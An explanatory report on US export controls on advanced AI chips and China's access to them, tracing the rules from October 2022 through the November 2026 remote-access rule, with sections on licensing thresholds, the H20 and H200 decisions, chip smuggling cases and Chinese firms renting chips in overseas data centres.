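# The November 2026 US export rule on AI chips in overseas data centres, and its likely effect on China's chip self-reliance

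## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States limits China's access to advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022 the EAR have required a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. For the next four years, Chinese companies could generally still rent the same chips remotely from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning that it takes effect at once and may change after public comment. It requires licences for chips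 sent to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Critics have long objected that such controls push China to build its own chips faster.

### What the chips do

A large AI model is a set of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. To train a model, a company runs huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. To run the finished model, a computer uses the parameters to calculate a reply to a user's input. Both jobs consist mostly of one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An AI chip has many small units that do this in parallel, hundreds of trillions of times a second in total.

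One chip is rarely enough to train or run a large AI model. The H100, made by the US company Nvidia, is no longer the company's best chip, but its published figures make the rules easy to follow. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a company needs thirteen H100s just to hold it. Training takes far more chips, because they must also store intermediate results and process the data in weeks rather than decades. A company with twice as many chips can finish the same training run in roughly half the time, if the links between the chips are fast enough, or it can train a bigger model. Once the model is in use, the number of chips limits how many people it can serve.

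Newer chips also do the same work more cheaply. Nvidia quotes April 2026 benchmarks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which producing a million tokens (fragments of words) from one model cost about $0.09 on the H100 and about $0.02 on the newer B200. The two tests used different software, so the chip does not account for the whole difference.

BIS justifies these controls by citing the military uses of AI. In the November 2026 rule, it argues that large amounts of computing power let a country train and run models that could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS calls these "SI" models, for "Super Intelligence", the term that official US texts now use instead of "AI" under an executive order.

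### Which chips the rules cover

An exporter has to establish five facts to find out whether a shipment needs a licence, as BIS explains in *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. (The last concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, and matters little for AI chips.)

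Exporters classify their own goods against an official list, the Commerce Control List. They may ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give, but an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any licence that the correct classification requires. The two most important entries here are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, so building a chip into a server does not take it out of the controls. Some related entries, whose numbers end in ".z", cover products that contain an advanced chip and were already controlled for another reason, such as encryption.

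Entry 3A090 sorts processors mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the text of the entry that BIS published in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one but takes more work to multiply, and the formula puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If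 a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

For the SXM version of the H100, Nvidia gives a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The EAR count the speed without the shortcut, which is half as much, as the University of Tübingen notes in *H100*, its guide to the chips in its own computing cluster. So:

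TPP of the H100 = (1,979 ÷ 2) × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits, the H100 runs twice as fast as at 16 bits on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. At 64 bits, a precision that scientists use more than AI companies do, it performs only 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 4,288. The EAR use the highest value, which puts the H100 at more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, for the customer to wire back together. The thresholds in the 2025 text are these:

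| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need beside the processor, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

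A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which puts it in 3A090.a. If the same chip had an area of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 3 and it would fall in 3A090.b. Neither entry covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips.

TPP is a crude measure of a chip's usefulness because it reflects only peak arithmetic speed. How fast a model trains or runs also depends on the speed of the chip's memory and of its links to other chips.

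### Where a chip is going, and who will use it

The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS takes the list from State Department notices, according to *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5". Advanced chips also need a licence for most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS drew up over national-security and missile-technology concerns. Since November 2026, the requirement has covered five more countries.

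A seller also needs a licence to supply a buyer located outside China if that buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it would to supply the parent in Beijing.

These controls are licensing requirements rather than a ban. BIS decides each application under a review policy, and the outcome can depend on which policy applies. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), for instance, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau and D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. BIS has chosen case-by-case review, which falls between the two, for the data-centre provision of the November 2026 rule. Standing permissions called "licence exceptions" also let exporters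 who meet stated conditions ship without applying.

Other controls depend on the end user (who receives the item) or the end use (what they do with it), and some of these apply even to goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. Many end-use controls apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In the EAR, this word has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech and includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS infers such awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller who sees warning signs and deliberately avoids asking questions has knowledge. Any control that relies on the seller is weaker because a seller who is deceived by a customer's convincing papers may not have knowledge.

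The EAR also distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Get Ready Here They Come*. BIS defines an in-country transfer in *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, if a company exports a server from California to Malaysia, sending it on to China is a reexport, and selling it to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer. A change in how the server is used can also be an in-country transfer, even if the server stays in the same place with the same owner.

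### Chips made in Taiwan

Most of the AI chips subject to US export controls are made outside the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, makes the H100 for Nvidia. When BIS introduced the first of the current controls in 2022, US factories made only 12 per cent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced ones, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a summary published for the American Society of International Law.

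US law reaches these chips through the foreign direct product rule. An item outside the United States can be "subject to the EAR" because it is of US origin, or because it contains more than a minimum share of controlled US parts. The direct product rule adds items that may contain no US parts at all. For AI chips, as BIS sets it out in *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, there are two routes:

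- The chip is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as controlled design software.
- The chip comes from a factory that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and this includes testing equipment.

The second route is the more powerful. A Chinese company might design an AI chip entirely by itself and order it from TSMC. If TSMC makes or tests the chip on a machine that derives from the listed US technology, and the chip's performance puts it in 3A090, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it. The 2024 text of the rule applied to chips going to certain groups of countries, or to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever those companies were located. The rule now applies to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, and Morrison Foerster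 considers BIS's decision to keep this scope in November 2026 a major development. Whether a chip subject to the EAR needs a licence still depends on the destination, the user and the use.

The rule works because almost every advanced chip depends on US technology at some stage. According to the 2023 summary, the risk is that Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines, and the rule would not cover those machines if they were built without US technology. The US government therefore also sought matching controls from the Netherlands and Japan.

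### Buying a chip and renting one

All of these concepts concern an item that goes somewhere or passes to someone. Remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, fits them badly because the chips stay where they are and keep the same owner. The customer sends data and instructions to a data centre, where the chips process them, and receives the results.

BIS addressed how export rules apply to cloud computing well before the current AI boom, in three advisory opinions that the law firm Latham & Watkins describes in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity is not the "exporter" when a customer uses that capacity to create controlled data and sends the data abroad. In 2011 it added that the provider does not need export licences for its foreign IT staff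 merely because customers keep controlled data on its network. In 2014 it held that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they do not download it. In effect, BIS treated cloud computing as a service, whereas its export rules for AI chips from 2022 onwards were about shipping goods.

Without a licence, nobody could deliver a rack of H100s to a Chinese company in Shanghai or to its subsidiary in Singapore. But a Malaysian company could buy the same rack and rent it to the Chinese company, which could then train its model over the internet. Some limits applied to remote access, because the EAR forbid US persons to support the spread of weapons of mass destruction, even if no goods change hands. But Latham & Watkins concludes that, for ordinary commercial AI work, the rules generally did not prevent users in China from remotely accessing chips in the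 United States or in countries where chips could be sent without a licence.

It is less certain how firm the legal ground was. Each of the three opinions dealt with specific facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. They also leave open whether someone who fills a data centre with chips for a single Chinese customer is really just selling a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

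Many in Congress thought that BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, said the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for it. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was still in a Senate committee. In November, BIS instead attached the new licence requirement to the chips themselves. A company needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A data-centre owner who already has the chips and later starts renting them out on that scale to such companies changes their end use, which counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move.

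## US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Until 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chip technology. That September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as AI the country needed "as large a lead as possible". BIS issued the first of the current controls three weeks later, on 7 October.

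The US controls went well beyond AI chips. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden-era rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, BIS first restricted sales of the chips themselves, then the software and machines China would need to make its own chips, and then the components it would need to build those machines.

### The link-speed test and the chips that avoided it

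The October 2022 rule required a licence for an AI chip only if the chip met two tests. Its computing power had to be at least 4,800 on the scale that BIS later named TPP, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second test because training a large model depends on fast links between chips.

Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, met both tests, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Slowing the links was therefore enough to take the chip out of the controls. Within weeks Nvidia had done this with the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and it later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Both new chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals, and Chinese companies could buy them without a licence for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained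 its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

CSIS lists other gaps in the rule. A company could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though this is inefficient. The rule was aimed mainly at buyers inside China, so a Chinese company could order through a subsidiary abroad. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips.

BIS closed most of these gaps in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and added the performance-density measure. This lowered the computing-power threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but only for chips with a high enough performance density, a condition missing from CSIS's description of the change. BIS also extended the licence requirement to buyers anywhere whose parent company is in China, and to 43 more countries from which it thought chips might be sent on. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary,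 warned companies that if they designed another chip to fit just under the new limits, she would "control it the very next day".

Nvidia designed a chip, the H20, that fell just below the thresholds in entry 3A090.b. The entry begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025.

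### Memory

The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when running a trained model, because the chip must reread the model's parameters to produce each piece of a reply. The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed.

In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. According to CSIS, HBM was a promising target because three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) made almost all of it, Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the second generation, and Huawei's best AI processors relied on HBM from Samsung. In the same round, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. It also published new warning signs for exporters to look for, after press reports of smuggled orders worth more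 than $100 million.

The HBM control covered only memory sold as a separate component. Memory built into a finished processor counted as part of that processor, and the H20 was still below the limits for processors. Nvidia could therefore keep selling Chinese companies the H20, which had 96 gigabytes of HBM, even though Huawei could no longer buy HBM for its own chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

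By the end of 2024, most of the remaining gaps in the controls involved other countries, through which Chinese buyers might obtain chips indirectly or rent them. In its last week in office, the Biden administration responded by imposing a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*. The rule's stated aims were to keep the most advanced AI from malicious actors, preserve access for allies, and let the US government see where the chips were and who used them.

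The rule sorted the world into three tiers:

- The first contained the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could obtain chips for use there with few limits.
- Most countries were in the second, including India, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 per chip, that is about 50,000 H100s.
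- In the third were Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial.

The caps had several exceptions. A buyer in a second-tier country could order chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the national quota. Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they met security standards and kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

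For the first time, BIS also controlled the parameters, or "weights", of the most powerful models. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take nearly ten months to perform that many operations.

The rule did not ban renting chips to Chinese companies, but it would have limited their remote access indirectly. A cap on the number of chips in Malaysia would also have capped how many the data centres there could rent to anyone, and the large cloud companies would have had to accept conditions on their customers. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it abandoned these limits too.

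In May 2025, days before the compliance date, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) summarises the press release in which BIS objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries placed in the second tier, and argued that the rule "stifled American innovation". Both BIS and the law firm called the decision a rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. Until then, Morrison Foerster notes, it was unclear which parts still applied, especially those that had only written earlier BIS guidance into law.

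BIS promised a replacement and issued three guidance documents in the meantime. In one, it listed signs that a customer might be diverting chips, such as having bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or being vague about its parent company. In another, it warned companies that dealing in certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because Huawei had probably had them made with US technology and without a licence.

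The remaining document dealt with training AI models, and until November 2026 it was the closest BIS came to controlling rented chips. In it, BIS stated that a company may need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it has "knowledge" that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China. The same applied to a change of use by someone who already had the chips, and to help from US persons. In each case, the supplier also had to know that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy therefore did not cover a Chinese company that trained a chatbot in a rented data centre, or a supplier who knew nothing of its customer's military ties.

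### The H20 in 2025

The Trump administration first tightened controls on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia, by letter rather than through a published rule, that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers and wrote off about $4.5 billion.

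Three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks, in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that Chinese developers should get used to US technology, and that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chip sales to China. Few sales followed, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

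### The H200 decision

In late 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is almost seven times that of the H20. The table shows how the rules treated the H200 and earlier Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
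| H100 | 15,832 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; licences available again from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Presumption of denial until January 2026; case-by-case review since |

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits include the H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, but exclude Nvidia's B200, whose TPP is 36,000.

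To qualify for this review, an exporter must show that selling to China will not make US customers wait longer for chips. Its shipments of a chip to China, measured by computing power, may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. A BIS spokesperson called these "significant additional national security-related requirements" (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

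TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing condition brings the chips into the United States on their way to China, which allowed the government to collect its share when they entered. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports a 25 per cent tariff on chips imported for this testing. Critics had objected to the 15 per cent arrangement for the H20 because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but it allows taxes on imports.

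Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips serves national security, because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on US products and gives them less reason to develop their own. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo on the events of January 2026 from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes this as the policy's ostensible aim but says the policy "does not appear to be altering" China's drive to replace US chips. The memo also predicts that the sales will help Chinese companies train better models in the short term, and that US officials will struggle to check compliance with the licence conditions once the chips are in China.

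### How many H200s China received

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures that Huamani and Rugaber report. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The US Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

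Accounts differ on how strict the reviews were. Nvidia describes a process that took more than six months, with strict conditions. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, cites three people who knew of pressure on staff to speed up approvals. They said the pressure came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS.

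For months after the US approved H200 sales to China, almost no chips were shipped. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia's results show the first sales in the quarter that ended in July. H200s for Chinese customers brought in less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, licensed sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, still only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Licensed sales to China over the two quarters totalled less than $3.3 billion.

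That total is hard to reconcile with an estimate in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s are stored in Hong Kong. Even at $20,000 each, these would be worth $12 billion, almost four times what Nvidia reported in licensed sales. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, some may have reached Hong Kong by other routes, or the estimate may be too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because it comes from Nvidia's accounts.

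Far fewer had entered mainland China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November, AsiaOne reports, and intermediaries had brought in smaller, unknown quantities. Washington had approved far more, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale, so China's own policy was by then the main limit on legal sales of the H200. Chinese companies clearly still wanted the chips, since the unofficial market price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

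On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang resigned that month, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne, she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had not ordered it. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

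At the start of December 2026, the January rule still allows Nvidia and AMD to apply for licences. Nvidia holds approvals that it is not using, and AMD has said only that it complies with US export law. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are designed to comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, they will bring in over ten times as much as all its licensed H200 sales in the two quarters to October.

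### The Remote Access Security Act

While BIS was reopening chip sales to China, Congress was trying to restrict remote access to chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority. According to the export-control lawyer Scott Wise, BIS could then require licences for remote access and impose penalties.

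This would be a significant change for cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems on BIS's older view that they provide a service. Wise expects they would have to check much more carefully who their customers are and keep records of individual transactions.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill in response to reports that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad to get around the chip controls. Its Senate backers are two Republicans, McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, but the bill had not left committee by March 2026.

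### How the executive rule came about

The administration had begun its own work by August, when The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group of officials had started on a rule in recent weeks. That was more than a year after BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

Senior officials were by then divided over how hard to press China. Caputo and Curi, citing interviews with six unnamed high-level sources, report that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips in May, in August and again on 5 November. Each time, the sources claim, the Commerce Department delayed it. At the last meeting, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, all argued for controls. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade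 war with China". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. The article is about action against suspected diverters, mainly the Singapore company Megaspeed, and does not mention the remote-access rule, so it helps explain the dispute more than the wording of the rule that followed.

By 12 November the rule was close to completion. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Huang had just resigned over allegations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. The scandal may well have sped up the rule, but it cannot have prompted it, since officials had started work on it by August.

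BIS announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Given the reported dispute, this reads as an effort by Commerce to distance itself from the rule, or by the Treasury to claim it, but neither department has explained the wording.

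In the press release, BIS gives a narrower reason than Sullivan did in 2022. It wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipments, and presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with those limits. But the US had loosened the limits in January. A Chinese company can now receive H200s in Shanghai if BIS grants a licence after case-by-case review. An overseas data centre needs a licence under the same kind of review to obtain H200s for large-scale rental to that company. The new rule matters more for Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies cannot buy under the January policy but could generally rent until November.

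## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the spy-agency report

Chinese companies have gained access to Nvidia's newest chips in two ways without being allowed to buy them. One is through smugglers, who bring the chips into China. This is called diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user or country that its licence or the law does not allow. The other is remote access, in which the companies rent chips that stay in data centres abroad. Smuggling these chips has broken US law since October 2022, but renting them out was generally legal until November 2026.

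Investigators know more about smuggling than about renting, because smuggling leaves customs entries, purchasing records and sometimes a criminal case. Renting leaves far fewer records, since a server that arrives lawfully in Malaysia and stays there appears in the trade data only once, whoever uses it afterwards. Better enforcement of the existing rules could have reduced smuggling but not renting, which the rules allowed.

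### How smugglers obtain the chips

A smuggler first needs a buyer that an American server maker will accept, typically a company in the United States or Southeast Asia that claims it will use the servers itself. When the servers arrive, the company passes them to a freight forwarder, which sends them to Hong Kong or mainland China, often through another country and under a false description. The server maker may never learn that they were shipped on.

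The US Justice Department described one such network on 8 December 2025, when it announced a case called Operation Gatekeeper. It said the network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". A Texas businessman and his firm pleaded guilty. The Wire China (2026) notes that President Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, so the government was prosecuting people for smuggling a chip it was about to license.

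Other US cases are smaller. In one, Semafor reports, prosecutors indicted two Americans and two Chinese citizens over an alleged attempt to smuggle $4 million worth of Nvidia chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers. In another, Fortune (2026) reports that Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly sent his business partner a draft pitch in March 2024 for partners who could help move Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Kelly allegedly called the business "lucrative". The cases suggest that high prices in China attract smugglers without any help from the Chinese state.

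### How many chips smugglers have moved

Public records give a firm but very low count. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Sellers bundled them into much larger contracts and supplied them through companies without the proper credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

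C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips in Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments, worth about $13.4 million, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that is roughly 450 chips, or about one eight-chip server per shipment. C4ADS counted some 500 chips in all, only about a quarter of the number in the cluster on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

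C4ADS reasonably considers its figures almost certainly too low. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would miss any server that a smuggler called "computer parts". The university records also covered only about six months.

Purchasing records can also be misread in the other direction. Tom's Hardware describes a New York Times analysis of 3,800 Chinese military procurement records on high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025. About 500 of them show military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware, including units that work on simulated nuclear explosions and cyberattacks. These requests don't prove that any chips were delivered, and some predate the controls on the chips in question. The records are good evidence that the Chinese military wants the chips, but a poor guide to how many it has.

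Analysts have to extrapolate to estimate the total. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion. The range is wide because the estimate rests largely on fragmentary evidence, such as press accounts of individual smuggling networks.

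The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 that April. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it gives service and support only to authorised buyers.

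| Source | Period | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, universities | July 2025 to January 2026 | Chinese government records | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
| C4ADS, shipments | 2023 to 2025 | Southeast Asian trade data | 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | US criminal investigation | At least $160 million, including attempts |
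| Financial Times | Three months from April 2025 | Contracts, filings and interviews | At least $1 billion |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Extrapolation from partial evidence | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 |

One criminal network allegedly handled about ten times the value of everything C4ADS found in its records. That makes a true total in the tens of thousands of chips a year or more quite plausible, but it doesn't show where in Grunewald and Fist's range the total lies. Their estimate is also for 2024. Since then the United States has approved large sales of the H200, and the newest chips are heavier, hotter and harder to hide, because Nvidia sells many of them in liquid-cooled racks of 72.

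Even so, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. According to The Cipher Brief, a US security news site, the buyers allegedly ordered servers for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia. The Information reported that they set up the servers there, let the suppliers inspect them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this and called such smuggling far-fetched, but promised to pursue any tip. If the report is right, an inspection soon after delivery offers little protection, because the chips may be moved afterwards.

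### Which Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips without such deception. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest large language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, and that more companies had moved training abroad after the April restrictions on the H20. The Chinese companies typically leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners. The newspaper described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models in China.

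Foreign data centres do not suit every job. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so a company that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese customer's private records usually has to do so in China. Training data can also be awkward to move. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the data over the internet would have taken months. They trained their model on rented servers there and flew home with the results.

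Press reports describe three large arrangements in enough detail to count the chips:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai company, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. An Indonesian telecoms company owned them.
- Tencent gained access to most of a group of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan through the Japanese company Datasection, according to the Financial Times in December 2025.
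- ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026.

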